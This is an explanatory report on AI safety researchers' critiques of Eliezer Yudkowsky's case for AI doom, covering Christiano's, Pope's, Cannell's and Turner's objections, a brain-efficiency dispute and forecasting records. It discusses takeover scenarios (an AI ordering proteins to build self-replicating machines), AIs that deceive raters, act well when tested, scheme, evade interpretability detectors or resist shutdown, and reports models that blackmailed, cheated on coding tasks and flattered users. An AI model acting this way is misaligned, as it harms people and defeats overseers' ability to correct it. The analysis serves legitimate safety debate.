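# Criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasoning and style by AI safety researchers

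## What did Yudkowsky argue, and which safety researchers objected?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist. He argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would almost certainly kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. Many researchers who study the dangers of AI share his alarm but object to his reasoning and conduct. They say he is overconfident, makes claims that are hard to disprove, dismisses research on existing systems, and discourages others. Hardly anyone on either side of the dispute thinks advanced AI is safe.

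In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first to study how to keep a very capable AI from harming people. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, where most of this debate took place.

This report uses a few terms from the forum. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Prosaic alignment* is alignment research that uses existing machine-learning methods, assuming that advanced AI will come from them. *Foom*, or hard takeoff, is an AI improving itself from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within days or months. A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity.

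### The argument

Critics most often respond to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 numbered points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will be fatal. Yudkowsky would settle for an AGI that performs some world-changing feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and does not ask for perfect or provable alignment. He considers the problem solvable in principle, and guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he argues that nobody is on course to solve the problem in the time available.

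Yudkowsky sees no reason for a general AI to stop near the human level, since AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, overtook everything people had learned about Go after roughly a day of playing against itself. In his standard example of an attack that needs no army, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins to produce microscopic machines that can build more. He argues that holding back would not help for long, because the chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do so. A careful developer would therefore have to use its own AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else, but he thinks any AI strong enough for that is also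 strong enough to be lethal.

The second step is that nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into such a system. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. A good score is evidence about the outputs, but it doesn't establish what the system is aiming at, if anything. Yudkowsky's main analogy is human evolution: natural selection favoured only leaving descendants, yet it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. The measure is also unreliable, because when people supply the ratings, an AI can earn a high one by deceiving them.

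The *first critical try* is the first time anyone runs an AI able to defeat humanity. If it failed, nobody could correct the failure. Engineers usually get difficult things right by getting them wrong first. Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from losing the chance to try again, and that with unlimited retries people would work out the answer within a century.

Yudkowsky grants that developers can practise on weaker systems and learn from them. His fourth step is that the worst failures stay hidden until the critical try. An AI has no reason to start a fight with its makers until it expects to win. A system that understands its situation may also behave well in tests because it knows they are tests. He thinks that abilities may rise sharply, so that many safeguards fail at about the same time. In the extreme case, called foom, almost no time passes between the last harmless system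 and the first lethal one.

Finally, he argues that no existing plan deals with any of these problems. He writes that a civilisation on course to survive would have a written plan, and its leading people would be looking for flaws in it. In his view, there are only proposals with obvious flaws, and researchers in the field mostly choose problems they can publish on. People also objected to the scorn with which he made these points.

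### The critics

The public argument took shape in late 2021, when MIRI released a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and several more hopeful researchers. One was Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, who had written a well-known introduction to the risks of AGI. Ngo suggested that AI systems well short of being able to destroy the world might do useful alignment research or draw up plans for people to check and carry out. Yudkowsky answered that a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous no matter who carries it out. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind who ran a newsletter on the field's papers, agreed that AI capable of far-reaching plans is frightening, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought an imperfect safeguard might hold long enough to matter, and an AI's goals might turn out tolerable without enormous effort. He also expected developers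 to coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks.

The third critic is Paul Christiano, whose objections other researchers cite most. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, he was working at the Alignment Research Center on ways to align future machine-learning systems. He had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and is the best-known product of prosaic alignment.

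Yudkowsky's list *AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022. Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which received more votes on LessWrong than any other post linking to the list. The same month, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI urged people not to defer to Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. Garfinkel had argued for years that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe were weaker than their reputation suggested, though he took the risk seriously enough to make AI governance his career. In August, members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions on each point in the list.

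A second round of criticism began in February 2023, after Yudkowsky told the podcast *Bankless* that AI was all but certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responded to the interview segment by segment. Pope describes himself as an alignment insider and put his own probability of AI doom at around 5%. He works on shard theory, an account of how human values form through learning, and thinks developers could guide a similar process in AI. He replies to the evolution analogy that evolution could shape only the brain's learning machinery and its rewards, whereas training acts directly on what an AI values. Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong about the brain as a computer and had published his own alignment proposal, disputed foom instead, arguing that the brain already runs close to the physical limits of efficiency, which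 leaves an AI less room for a sudden leap.

Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, had proved theorems about when optimal behaviour tends towards gaining power, and people often cited them in support of views like Yudkowsky's. But in a 2024 essay he argued that many of the standard arguments for AI catastrophe are wrong. He still worries about the technology, and writes in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Alex Turner* that he expects AI to "go very wrong by default". In 2026 he resigned from Google DeepMind over its sales of AI to the military, as he explains in *why i left google deepmind*, written under his pen name, turntrout.

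Yudkowsky's position barely changed in these years. In August 2025 he and others at MIRI restated it for newcomers in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it. The possibility of averting it is a change of emphasis from *AGI Ruin*, where he had argued that restraint by the major developers would only bring a delay unless hardware and software progress halted worldwide. A month later he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which drew a new set of critical reviews and rebuttals. In April 2026 LessWrong carried a post re-evaluating the 2022 list against the state of AI, and in August it carried an interview with Turner about his disagreements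 with Yudkowsky.

### How much they agree on

Christiano's reply lists 27 disagreements, but it opens with 19 substantive agreements. He accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects no consensus about the danger before it is real, and he would not count on a sensible response even if there were one. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, but he lowered them after COVID-19. He thinks the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world will probably take years, but might take months.

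He also concedes much of the technical case. He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that systems with very different motives could all score well in training, because scoring well is how a system keeps its influence. He doubts there is any reward function he would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as it could. He also agrees that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties and that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. His own research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong. He notes that a report from the Alignment Research Center describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them also appear in that list.

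This leaves the first two of the five steps in *AGI Ruin* largely intact. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about the first critical try. Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on that try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn little about it beforehand. He accuses Yudkowsky of treating the second claim as if it followed from the first. This is a little unfair to the wording of *AGI Ruin*, which states that weaker systems will yield all sorts of information. But it then discounts most of that information because the problems of a superintelligence will look different or will not yet have appeared. Christiano answers that researchers can provoke some of those problems early. For instance, they can study deception in systems too weak to do harm with it. He also expects AI to improve gradually, and to speed up alignment research before it can overpower anyone.

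The main disagreement is over how much of what people learn from weak AI will still hold for AI strong enough to overpower humanity. Someone who expects almost none of it to hold will end up nearly as certain as Yudkowsky. Christiano expected a good deal of it to hold, and in 2022 he put the risk of humanity losing control in this way at about 20%, with extinction somewhat less likely. Looking back on the exchange, one commenter judged that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano's post than to Yudkowsky's. This is an impression rather than a survey result, but it fits the replies that other researchers left under the post.

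Four years later Christiano sounds much more alarmed. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk in Toronto, and opened by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would have as much chance as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and lower if governments step in (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk for the coming year was nearer to 10% than to 1%.

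These numbers do not measure the same thing as Christiano's 20% estimate from 2022, which had no deadline and took likely precautions into account. His 2023 estimates are a closer match. He put the chance of takeover at 22% overall and at perhaps 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it. His newer estimate of even odds is therefore less of a reversal than it seems, and the main change is in when he thinks a takeover could happen. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano's reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke for himself, and he wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft.

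He has moved some way towards Yudkowsky on the level of danger, but he has not adopted Yudkowsky's reasoning. He told Patel that no single current approach offers better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves as their abilities grow. Yudkowsky had rejected that hope in the 2021 conversations, where he compared asking for an AI that does alignment research safely to asking for water that isn't wet.

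## Is he more certain than his arguments and predictions allow?

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises good considerations and then claims more than they support. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he writes that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". For example, Yudkowsky is fairly sure that nobody can train a powerful AI to imitate human thinking, because too much of that thinking is hidden. Christiano finds this plausible, but by 2022 progress in language models had moved him to something like even odds. Yudkowsky also expects sharp jumps in ability, partly because a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies the comparison badly and is "clearly overconfident" about the conclusion.

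Ngo agreed in a comment under the post. Yudkowsky had told him many times during their debate how hard he found it to explain his central ideas, and Ngo took this as a bad sign. He thought someone who understood the ideas well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain and had more to say about the details of human evolution and of goal-directed behaviour. He conceded that many of Yudkowsky's earlier listeners had been very bad at following him.

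Defenders can reply that skilled people often know more than they can put into words. Christiano agrees, and gives the example of a mathematician with a strong sense of which theorems are true. But that mathematician has spent years finding out which guesses led to proofs, and mathematicians who disagree settle it with a proof. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence. Christiano therefore wants either written arguments that stand up to objections or forecasts that beat other people's. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could describe his opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them.

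Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty is no reason for optimism. An engineer who is badly wrong about rockets does not usually find that his first one lands on target using half the expected fuel. This is a good reply to anyone who goes from "we don't know" to "it will probably be fine". But it assumes that a good outcome is a small target, like a safe landing, which many of his critics dispute. If ordinary training tends to produce tolerable goals, ignorance about the details is much less worrying.

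### A test case: how efficient is the brain?

Most of these disagreements concern things nobody can measure yet. One exception is Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. If he is right, an AI could in principle be far more capable than a person while using the same power. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" here and argued that the brain is close to the best possible design.

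The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to absorb heat to make up for this. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, or about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7×10²¹ erasures a second. Divided among 2×10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, that is about 3×10⁷ erasures per synapse per second. Yudkowsky's figure therefore implies that each synapse does useful work equivalent to only about 70 erasures a second.

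Cannell thinks a synapse does much more than that. It stores the strength of a connection, multiplies incoming signals by it, and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimates that one multiplication at eight-bit precision uses about 6,000 electronvolts when a physical quantity such as electric charge carries the signal. This is some 300,000 times the Landauer minimum for a single bit. If every synapse did this 100 times a second, which he gives as the brain's natural clock rate, the total would be about 19 watts, almost the brain's whole power supply.

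He has three reasons for setting the energy requirement so high. Thermal noise flips bits stored at close to the minimum energy, so he estimates that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, some 50 times the minimum. An analogue signal needs many charged particles to stand out from the noise. Sending signals through the brain's wiring also uses energy.

A LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil disputed all three in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Storing a bit reliably may take more energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, as a paper Cannell cites explains. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue, and the minimum energy for digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, more than 18,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting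 through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil concluded that Cannell had shown at most that a better machine would be hard to engineer.

Cannell replied that he had always meant ordinary computers, which lose their energy as heat at every step, and that almost nobody was working on the alternative. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He also thought Yudkowsky must have meant the same kind of computer, because Yudkowsky had blamed the brain's inefficiency on pumping ions.

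Yudkowsky joined the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), a post by a reader who admired Cannell's analysis but could not judge it. The comments appear without names, but another participant, spxtr, identifies these as his. Yudkowsky pointed out that a single signal across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell has to pump back, and that thousands of ions flood through the cell membrane and have to be pumped out again. He asked how a process made of such irreversible steps could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that the synapse was doing a complicated job and that a precise analogue signal needs many particles. Yudkowsky said this still didn't explain why the job required 10,000-fold redundancy.

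According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the contest drew over a hundred technical comments, and four people won $150 each, including DaemonicSigil and spxtr. The organiser rewarded new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. One winner calculated that a real 100-metre cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the minimum Cannell had proposed. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, was much more sceptical of it after the contest and thought the model behind Cannell's wiring estimates was probably invalid.

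Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the dispute mattered little, because a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter calculated that an AI using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, and said that chips were in short supply, not energy. This left Cannell with a narrower claim, that an AI could not make itself many times more intelligent overnight on the hardware it already had. That claim also depends on how much the AI's software could improve, and Cannell admits that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative".

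Yudkowsky had the better argument about physical limits, against a critic who had called him "brazenly naively overconfident", so his confident tone was not a reliable sign that he was wrong. The exchange does not establish his exact figure, which depends on how much of a synapse's activity counts as useful work.

### His record as a forecaster

Christiano also argues that if the past twenty years support Yudkowsky's way of thinking, it should produce better forecasts than other people's. He offered to predict the answers to any questions Yudkowsky chose, or to supply the questions himself, and expected to do slightly better than Yudkowsky. In the 2021 conversations, Ngo had similarly asked for advance predictions rather than explanations fitted to events afterwards.

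Yudkowsky and Christiano expect much the same near future. Yudkowsky describes his own scenario as business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way. Until then, both would extend the same straight lines on a graph. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has a bad habit of finding something that will matter in the long run and asserting without evidence that it will matter soon, but always late enough that events have not yet contradicted him. Christiano says this makes Yudkowsky's track record "impossible to assess".

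*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by Ben Garfinkel, collects several of Yudkowsky's older forecasts, which are easier to score. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought people would almost certainly misuse it. In 2001 he apparently believed his small team could build an AI surpassing humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined "a brain in a box in a basement": a few programmers with some deep insights and little computing power write an AI that improves its own code and takes over. Christiano adds that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson.

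Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He thinks they still show a tendency towards dramatic, overconfident forecasts, and he finds the nanotechnology forecast uncomfortably similar to the present warning about AI. He put the risk from AI this century in the low to middle single digits, as a percentage. He advised giving Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

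Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003 long before Garfinkel wrote. A commenter from MIRI pointed to a series of essays, with titles such as *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, in which Yudkowsky examines his early mistakes. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky mostly explains there why he was slow to see the danger of AI, and says little about why he had been so sure about nanotechnology. The AI forecast has also held up better than it first appears. In 1999, when most people would have called the idea of transformative AI ridiculous, Yudkowsky's best guess for its arrival was 2020.

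Yudkowsky says that he came out of the 2008 debate better than Hanson, and that AI based on neural networks became general faster and earlier than even he had argued. Hanson had stressed computing power and data, which turned out to be central. But he had also praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected AI to need many specialised parts. Today one simple design can handle many different tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Christiano thinks Hanson's picture was closer to how gradual and widely shared progress has been, though he thinks Hanson's timelines look bad.

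Ngo defended Yudkowsky's record, though he agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He argued that people who never make large claims have no embarrassing misses, and that anyone who opens up a new subject will have a mixed record. He would follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's, but would discount Yudkowsky's certainty. Garfinkel later accepted that he had not properly supported his advice about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, but he stood by the charge of bias.

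Ngo thought the discount would rarely change a practical decision. Rohin Shah disagreed, citing money spent on preventing pandemics that could end humanity. This work matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone first, but it keeps more than half its value if that chance is below 50%. Shah got the 99.99% figure second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, which would still cut the value of the work by a factor of 20.

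Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually put numbers on one testable question, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* fairly records this as a win for him over Christiano. But Yudkowsky had given the result only about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour him by about two to one on questions of this kind. The result is evidence about how fast AI improves, but very weak evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

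### Could anything prove him wrong?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further than Christiano in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, and Erdil was also one of the winners of the brain-efficiency prize. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should make predictions about the systems that companies train today. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they say, no observation can count against it until it is too late.

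Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence, on the grounds that developers trained the AI to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The biscuits could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign of a plot. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know much more about why colleagues bake than about what training does to an AI's motives.

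The book's online appendix offers evidence from real systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are thoroughly human. Both readings fit the evidence, because neither side had said beforehand which kinds of bad behaviour would count as alien.

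They also make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone today, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI to bide its time, so the lack of open plots is not evidence against his theory, but it is also little evidence for it, since everyone who thinks AI is safe expects the same thing. Christiano's version of the complaint is more accurate. He says that the theory could turn out to be false, but that people would have few chances to find out early.

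Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an end point can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. This is a fair answer to critics who demand a detailed timetable. But people are sure the ice will melt because they have seen it happen many times, and because thermodynamics has passed many other tests. The prediction about superintelligence has no such record, so any certainty about it has to come from the arguments alone.

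The two views do differ on one earlier stage. Christiano expected AI to become useful for research well before it became lethal. He read Yudkowsky as expecting the reverse order, with AI improving itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions in other fields. He also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to act, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things and would select against any that held back.

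By November 2026 the order of events looked more like Christiano's. AI was already producing the mathematical results that had alarmed him, and no system had taken over. This is evidence against the view that AI will go almost directly from harmless to lethal. It is much weaker evidence that alignment research will speed up as well. Mathematics is unusually favourable because a computer can check a proof line by line, and nobody has a similar way to check a plan for controlling a superintelligence.

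## Is he wrong to dismiss alignment research on current AI systems?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that a billion dollars spent on AI safety research would "produce mostly noise". Much of his reasoning comes from computer security, where a system can pass every ordinary test and still be easy to break into. He set out this reasoning in 2017 in two fictional dialogues between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who keeps hoping the problem is easier than it is.

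### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes a habit of seeing how someone could abuse ordinary things. When a friend was surprised that a toy company would mail live ants to its customers, Schneier noticed that it would mail them to anyone he named.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) calls this the easier half of the skill. An "ordinary paranoid" worries that a thief will read the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must be somewhere on the machine, and a thief who can read the password file can probably read the key too. Hiding seven keys in seven places barely helps, because a trick that reveals the first will probably reveal the rest.

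The better solution is not to store passwords at all. The computer puts each password through a hash, a one-way function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and keeps only the result. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares it with the stored result. Encryption blocks one imagined attack, but with hashing, security no longer depends on keeping the file secret, because a thief who reads all of it still has no password to type in.

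Coral wants the case for a system's safety to rest on a few factual assumptions. She would replace "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope, with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits means about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would find a given one about one time in a thousand. People can then ask whether they believe each claim.

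Yudkowsky steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AI. He had once proposed measuring how fast an AI was improving itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. The other person doubted that it could improve so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. He said the AI should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. It should also use only abilities that an operator has approved, so that safety doesn't depend on someone pressing a stop button in time. In his view, an AI that would hurt people if it suddenly became all-powerful is in some sense already trying to hurt them.

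This puts the burden of proof on whoever calls a system safe. *AGI Ruin* describes a civilisation that is likely to survive, where anyone who points out a possible lethal problem gets either a solution or a reason why it won't arise. They aren't told that nobody can be sure yet and everyone must wait for experiments.

The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, explains why Yudkowsky has so little patience with partial improvements. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods, and its head plans to think about security later. Coral puts the odds against him at a million to one. Good advice might make success five times more likely, but the odds would still be 200,000 to one. If he had started with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%. By the same reasoning, the dismissal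 follows only for someone who is already nearly certain of failure. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive should value research that improves the odds a little.

### Is machine learning like computer security?

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope doubts that lessons from security or rocketry carry over to neural networks. A rocket or a cipher usually fails if someone rearranges its parts, but neural networks tolerate such changes much better. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add together the resulting changes in their weights to get one model that is good at several of those tasks.

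Pope's main point is that alignment research usually has no adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. Training doesn't adapt to defeat the developers' methods in this way, so Pope thinks a technique that produced good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution. Users do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself. He also thinks an AI needs to steer away from situations that would corrupt it, but doesn't have to withstand every possible input, since extreme pain or hunger could make any person act badly.

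The first dialogue partly anticipates this. When Amber says that security is hard because of the adversary, Coral answers that the real difficulty is optimisation, meaning any process that searches hard for a particular outcome. She imagines a program with about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Random use would not hit one before the end of the universe, but a deliberate search might. Training is also a search for whatever scores well, and even with no adversary it can find a way of scoring well that the developers never intended.

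The 99% figure also depends on how the failures are distributed. Pope suggests getting closer to 100% by training several AIs and having them check one another. That works if they fail independently. If the same method produced all of them, they may share a flaw, which would make the extra AIs like the extra keys in Coral's example.

Pope is more convincing about feedback. Yudkowsky says that people prove their expertise in security by breaking things, but this works because everyone can see when a system is broken. Alignment researchers often can't agree on whether a proposal is broken. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AI that would value human happiness, which it would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but points out that Yudkowsky's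 objection assumes a trained AI will try to maximise its reward signal, which is disputed. Someone who thinks they have found a flaw in a proposal may only have shown that it conflicts with their own theory of how AI learns.

Pope also extends his objection to the evolution analogy, arguing that people's love of ice cream is little evidence about whether an AI that behaves well in training will behave well afterwards. Evolution did not pass on what each person had learned, so people today had to learn their tastes anew, and eating ice cream rewarded them directly. They did not train on gazelle meat and then change their behaviour in new surroundings.

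In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipates this kind of reply, saying that critics will find reasons to ignore the only known case in which an outside optimisation process produced a general intelligence. But a single case is weak evidence about a process that works differently in the respect that matters. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. He suspects that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might stop working at abilities far beyond ours.

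Defenders of the security mindset can argue, without either analogy, that many goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. If those claims are right, developers need unusual caution whether or not AI resembles a password file. Pope's objections therefore weaken the case for expecting failure, but developers still need to explain why a particular system is safe.

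### What can researchers learn before the first critical try?

One weakness of the security field is that people who warn of an attack that never comes rarely face consequences for being wrong. One remedy is to ask them for a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. Christiano's proposal to study deception in weak models would do something similar for AI.

*AGI Ruin* sets three conditions for alignment research on current systems to work. Researchers must foresee the problems that will appear later, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still hold in the more powerful system. Yudkowsky writes that this "sounds possibly kinda hard". His example of a late problem is an AI that deceives its developers by deliberately behaving better than it is. He guesses that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after this one.

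Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this ordering hardly changes the odds. If researchers fail to solve deception, they lose anyway. If they solve it, they can study the remaining problems in systems that no longer deceive them. This answer is good as long as researchers can tell a real solution from one that only appears to work, and a deceptive AI would try to make that difficult.

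Christiano also denies that developers will have to apply a method that works on a weak AI directly to a superintelligence. He says they can keep training as abilities gradually increase and correct the method along the way. He thinks having only one critical try is more of an institutional problem than a scientific one. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to finish the research first. A commenter on his post took a middle position, that experiments might prevent the embarrassing failures but still leave some that nobody could have prepared for.

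Christiano also objects to how Yudkowsky rejects whole lines of research. He argues that a flaw in one version of a method doesn't rule out the method, because later researchers can choose a different version. Yudkowsky would have to argue that none of them will find one that works. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky readily assumes an AI will find a way around an obstacle, but is much less willing to assume this of people. For instance, *AGI Ruin* mentions that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down. Christiano considers this weak evidence that the problem is unworkable, since MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

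Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is Christiano's main example. *AGI Ruin* makes three objections to relying on it:

- Nobody knows what the numbers inside these systems mean, so nobody can tell whether an AI is planning to kill people.
- Discovering such a plan in one AI would not show developers how to build a stronger AI without one.
- Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts would partly teach it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

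Christiano agrees that interpretability is hard and that many people are too hopeful about it. But he calls Yudkowsky "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field" and says he would have had more sympathy with a moderately confident claim. Yudkowsky's objections are also narrower than they look. The third applies to training against a detector, but developers could instead use the detector only to decide whether to run a system. Yudkowsky accepts that a careful company might refuse to run an AI after seeing a murderous plan, but objects that a less careful one would go ahead two years later. That is a problem of competition between companies, and convincing evidence of such a plan might help governments deal with it.

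The two men also argued in the comments about AI that learns by imitating people. Yudkowsky agreed that imitation can produce powerful systems, but said that in the limit it produces an AI with its own aims that has worked out how to imitate humans. Christiano answered that the important question is whether this happens before or after AI becomes superhuman. Language models in 2022 appeared to solve problems because they were copying people who solve problems. He took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that an AI with its own aims would emerge later than Yudkowsky feared.

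Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, gave a theoretical reason why Christiano's trend might not continue. She treated an imitator as a learner that gives simpler explanations higher probability. The networks of the time were too small to contain a model of a whole human brain. Larger ones might have room, but such a model is so complicated that the learner would initially give it a very low probability. A more sophisticated agent could use what it knows about the rest of the world to predict some features of the brain. If training came to favour such agents as networks grew, the good record of smaller imitators would be weak evidence about larger ones.

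### Turner's objection

Alex Turner goes further than Christiano. In a 2024 memo, he quotes his own review of *AGI Ruin*, in which he wrote that reading the list made him more optimistic because he noticed how many of its arguments were "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution". He avoids calling Yudkowsky overconfident because that would suggest Yudkowsky gives extreme answers to reasonable questions, and Turner thinks many of the questions themselves have no good evidence behind them.

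The memo mainly disputes an argument that training will probably produce an AI that schemes, meaning one that feigns good behaviour while pursuing goals of its own. The argument is that far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely. Turner replies that by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to learn to add. Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen, so counting the possible functions doesn't show which one training will find.

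This undermines one argument for scheming, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Turner also excludes AIs that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own, and he accepted in the comments that long training of this kind could be a very bad idea. Developers have since moved in that direction by using reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and a widening range of other tasks. The memo is therefore less reassuring about the systems of 2026 than about the ones he was discussing.

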